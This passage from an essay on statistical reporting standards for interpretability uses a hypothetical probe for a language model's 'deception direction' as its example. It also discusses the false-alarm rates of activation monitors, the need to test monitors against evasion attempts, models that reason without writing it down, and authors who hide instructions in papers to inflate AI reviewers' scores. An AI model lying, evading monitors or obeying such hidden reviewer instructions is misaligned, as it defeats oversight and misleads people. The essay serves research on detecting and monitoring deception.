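The direction also has to add information that known directions lack. A probe using scores on the known directions for truth, refusal and uncertainty has an AUC of 0.83. Adding the new direction raises it to 0.84, and the interval for the gain is 0 to 0.02. The whole interval is below the minimum of 0.03, so the researcher can't present the direction as a new discovery. It does detect lies, but mostly through information already in the known directions.

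### Intervening

For the causal claim, the researcher removes the direction while the model answers 500 new scenarios, and does the same with 20 random directions for comparison. The last row of the table shows a different outcome that would have sunk the claim:

| | Lies | Honest answers | Refusals and nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Random direction removed (average) | 39% | 55% | 6% |
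| Deception direction removed | 22% | 71% | 7% |
| Outcome that would sink the claim | 22% | 57% | 21% |

Removing the direction lowers lying by 18 points, with an interval of about 12 to 24, and the model gives honest answers instead. In the last row, lying falls just as far, but refusals and nonsense account for 16 of the 18 points. The two outcomes would look identical in a report that gave only the rate of lying.

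The surviving claim is narrower than the original. When a scenario rewards lying, a direction at layer 18 of one model helps separate lies from honest answers, and removing that direction makes the model more honest. The direction largely overlaps with known ones, and the evidence doesn't cover other kinds of deception.

A circuit needs a similar report, but the log should also include every ablation method, metric, order of averaging and cutoff tried, since each can change the score. The researcher should also say which connections remain when they draw a new sample of examples. If another circuit scores equally well but shares few connections with the reported one, the claim to have found *the* circuit fails, and the report should describe both.

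### Running the code

Publishing the code lets others check that the numbers came from the analysis described in the paper. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that does this for interpretability research. The agent compares a project's plan with its code, runs the code, and tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report. It also tests whether the findings apply to a new model or new data.

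The evaluation covered 30 projects. In ten, AI agents replicated an established finding. In another ten, agents explored open questions, such as which circuits respond to sarcasm. People wrote the other ten. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which includes whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

Many failures were mundane, such as missing packages. A more worrying one came from an AI agent's study of how a model predicts several tokens in a row. Its report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original agent had calculated the figure on only some of the examples. The corrected correlation was stronger, but nobody could have found the discrepancy by reading the report.

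These failure rates don't describe the published literature, because AI agents produced two thirds of the projects. The checking was also strict, since the agent evaluated each project three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. A check with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each run would have a 14% chance over three independent runs.

Human judges, all of whom helped write the study, found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. It agreed with the judges more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% when Bai and colleagues stopped it from running the code. That comparison is the best evidence for running code during peer review, though it covers only 30 projects, each with one judge.

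### Standards for different uses

Requiring all of this for every observation would stop researchers from sharing early ideas. A sensible standard depends on what other people will do with the result:

| | Exploratory note | Published claim | Monitor in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | A rough count | A full log | A full log, including changes after launch |
| Data | One set is enough | A separate confirming set | Unfamiliar kinds of deception, chosen by another team |
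| Comparison | Optional | Simple baselines and a matched null | The best alternative at the same rate of false alarms |
| Intervention | Optional | Required for a causal claim | Attempts to evade the monitor |
| Repetition | Optional | New samples, and every model the claim covers | After every round of training |

Anthropic's interpretability team already labels some work as exploratory. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens", a tool for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The team asks readers to treat the results there like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey still released their code, the lenses and an online demonstration. Labeling a result exploratory does little harm if later papers keep the label, but they often cite preliminary findings without it.

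*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) includes the kind of comparison that is useful in published claims. Individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Readers can therefore tell when neurons are worth using, such as when nobody has labeled any examples.

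Monitors need the strictest standard because people act on their output. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general, calling many techniques new and their limits poorly understood.

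The invented deception direction shows why a publishable result may be inadequate for this purpose. Suppose its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for lies and honest answers. At an AUC of 0.84, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers catches only 18% of lies. If the model gives a million answers a day and one in 1,000 is a lie, the result is:

- 180 lies that the monitor catches
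- 820 lies that it misses
- 9,990 honest answers that it flags

Fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help, but to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 independent honest answers with no false alarms.

A weak monitor may still be useful as a second layer if it catches lies that the main one misses. Suppose a text monitor misses 20% of lies. Adding the probe cuts this to about 16% if the two miss lies independently, but leaves it at 20% if the probe catches only lies that the text monitor also catches. A team that plans to combine monitors should therefore measure how much their errors overlap.

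*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests probes that flag attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks. It found the probes an effective complement to classifiers that don't look inside the model, but both had difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of input. It also acknowledges that many of the error bars were too large to recommend a single design. Some of the designs came from AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automated algorithm search. Such a system can try far more candidates than a person can, so its log should be part of the evidence.

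### Where existing proposals differ

Interpretability researchers have proposed several ways to improve reporting, which catch different errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* focuses mostly on inference. It asks researchers to state what they are explaining, which explanations they considered, how well the best one fits, and which alternatives they can't rule out. They don't have to write this in formal notation, but should be able to say it if asked. They can still choose a question that favours their preferred explanation, but they must disclose the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

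Bai and colleagues execute the code, which catches errors that a careful statistical plan does not prevent, such as a script that calculates the wrong metric. But a correct script would still reproduce the apparent sentiment components in a random BERT network every time. Although their checklist asks about statistical significance and effect size, the conclusion about BERT failed because it lacked a suitable comparison.

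In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose continuing review after publication on a shared platform for critiques, negative results, replications and partial results that don't fit into papers. Experts would turn good practices from the platform into guidelines, and another system would track the arguments each claim depends on. As an example of the confusion they hope to prevent, they cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

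Tracking which earlier findings a report depends on would matter for the deception direction, because its report uses the known truth direction as the baseline for what is new. If someone later showed that the truth direction mostly detects confident wording, researchers would need to recheck the conclusion about overlap, even though the original code and data had not changed.

These proposals fit together well, but a full log of trials needs more emphasis than any of them gives it. Checking the plan against the code can reveal an undisclosed change of method, but not earlier plans that the researcher deleted. AI agents could make a full log easier to keep, since they can record every analysis they run, provided that whoever runs them also publishes the records of abandoned projects.

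### Shared data and joint replications

Economists could argue productively about the factor zoo because they had much of the same data. Lim, Muthuraman and Sury (2026), in *QRAFTI*, describe CRSP as the usual source for stock returns and Compustat as the usual source for company accounts. Both require a subscription, which many universities and companies have. Chen and Zimmermann's open code let other economists challenge a result without first rebuilding hundreds of predictors.

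Economists also have standard tests for whether a new predictor differs from known ones and whether it remains valuable under practical constraints, such as trading costs. Lim and colleagues describe a set of these diagnostics by Novy-Marx and Velikov. Because reference data are available, Lim and colleagues can also check how well AI agents rebuild a factor from a written description, by comparing the resulting returns with the published series.

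Shared data has a drawback, though, because a lucky run of months will look equally convincing to every economist who uses it.

Interpretability has good equivalents for some of this. Anyone can download open models and ready-made SAEs, and researchers often release their tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The researchers released the training code and trained versions for popular open models. But many of their case studies concern Claude Opus 4.6, whose activations are not public, so outsiders can test the method but not those findings. The researchers also checked the findings with other techniques.

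Interpretability lacks a shared set of reference data for its claims. An economist can download the monthly returns of the value factor and compare them with a new version. A comparable resource for directions would include the vector, the exact model, the prompts, the scores of rejected candidates and the effects of interventions. The vectors would take up little storage. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, each direction needs about 16 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, so 10,000 directions would need roughly 160 megabytes.

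A large joint study like the one by Menkveld and colleagues would also be feasible. The organisers could give 50 teams the same open model and ask each to find a direction for deception, then compare the directions, their scores on a hidden test and the effects of removing each one from the model. An offer of co-authorship drew the finance teams and might attract teams here too.

### Testing the standard itself

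A strict procedure may reject many claims and still be bad at telling true ones from false ones. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) tests this for trading strategies by simulating them, with the real advantages set in advance. In the main simulation, exactly five of the 40 strategies have a real advantage. "Pure search" adopts whichever strategy had the best record in a 322-day training period. The "gate" adopts the best strategy that also passes four checks, such as remaining profitable without its five best days, and adopts nothing if none passes.

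Zheng also includes a control that adopts the pure-search winner at random, about as often as the gate adopts anything. If the gate makes as many errors as the control, it is merely cautious. The results depended on how strong the real strategies were:

| Typical t-statistic of the real strategies | Pure search: false adoptions | Gate: runs with an adoption | Gate: false adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
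| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Zheng concludes that the gate helps when real strategies are weak and only adds overhead once their t-statistics exceed about 2.5. The evidence for the weakest strategies is limited, because the gate adopted a strategy in only 1.7% of 400 runs, or about seven. At a t-statistic of 1.44, it made about 19 adoptions with no errors. At pure search's error rate, that would happen only about 0.5% of the time, so the gate does seem to select well. But it adopted a real strategy in fewer than 5% of those runs, compared with about 76% for pure search.

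An early version of the gate judged each strategy by its total return instead of its return relative to the market. Daily market swings were about three times as large as the strategies' own noise, so the gate rejected every candidate, including real ones with t-statistics of 4. To anyone who saw only the results, this looked like a poor batch of strategies.

A standard for latents could fail in the same way. Suppose it requires that removing a latent raise the model's average prediction error, the loss, by at least 0.001. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000 and removing it raises the loss there by 1, the average rises by only 0.0001. That latent would fail the standard, as would almost every other rare latent, and the researcher might conclude that the dictionary contained nothing important. Measuring the loss only where the latent is active would fix this.

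Interpretability researchers already test their tools on models in which they have planted a known property. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model, and agents with the natural-language tool did better than the baselines. To test a reporting standard, organisers could build 20 models in which a known internal signal causes lying, and 20 in which the signal accompanies lying but does not affect it. The claim that the signal causes lying should meet a standard for causal claims only in the first 20 models.

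Suppose a strict version of the standard accepts 14 triggers and one bystander, while a looser version accepts 19 triggers and six bystanders. The looser version would suit a first screen, and the strict version would suit a published causal claim. But one error among 20 bystanders is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 25%, so a serious test would need many more models. Planted signals may also be simpler than those that arise in ordinary training, which would make any standard look better than it is.

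### Cost, missed findings and targets

Much of the procedure requires little computation, though researchers may object that it takes too much work. One pass through the model yields activations at every layer and token position, so the 320 candidates require 2,400 passes, one for each response. The 99 random copies add about 238,000 passes, which is manageable for a small model but not for a very large one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some checks require far less computation, since shuffling labels requires no retraining and resampling can reuse stored activations.

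Writing good scenarios and checking the work take more human effort. Bai and colleagues' judges needed an average of 2.2 hours per project. That much time seems reasonable for a claim other people will build on, but excessive for one of a hundred ideas at a lab meeting.

A more serious drawback is that true findings can be lost. Suppose the deception direction improved on the text classifier by 0.05. The interval would lie entirely above the 0.03 minimum only 16% of the time with 250 confirming scenarios, compared with 87% of the time with 2,500. Until someone writes the extra scenarios, the report should call the result unresolved instead of negative, so that others can keep testing it.

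Researchers can also game any fixed hurdle. An economist must try about 370 worthless strategies to expect one t-statistic beyond 3, which was once a real obstacle but now takes a computer moments. Checklists have the same weakness, especially if AI systems both write and review the papers. Bai and colleagues note that some authors have hidden instructions in their papers to raise the scores of AI reviewers. Bai and colleagues also noticed, informally, that their agent could find more problems without a checklist. A hidden confirming set, held by people who didn't do the search, is harder to game than a published threshold. Even then, the holders should limit how many times each team can submit.

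Others argue that practical tasks make most of this unnecessary. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving specific safety problems. It recommends testing progress on "proxy tasks", such as discovering the hidden goal of a deliberately altered model or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A plausible label alone is unlikely to produce success on such a task, and someone who only wants a working tool can skip asking whether a direction is new or unique.

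However, researchers can overfit to a practical task too. On a benchmark of 100 independent problems with a success rate of about 50%, each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If a team tries 20 equally good methods, the best score will typically be about 9 points above the true rate by luck. Practical tasks therefore replace some of the steps, but the team still has to report how many methods it tried and test the winner on new problems.
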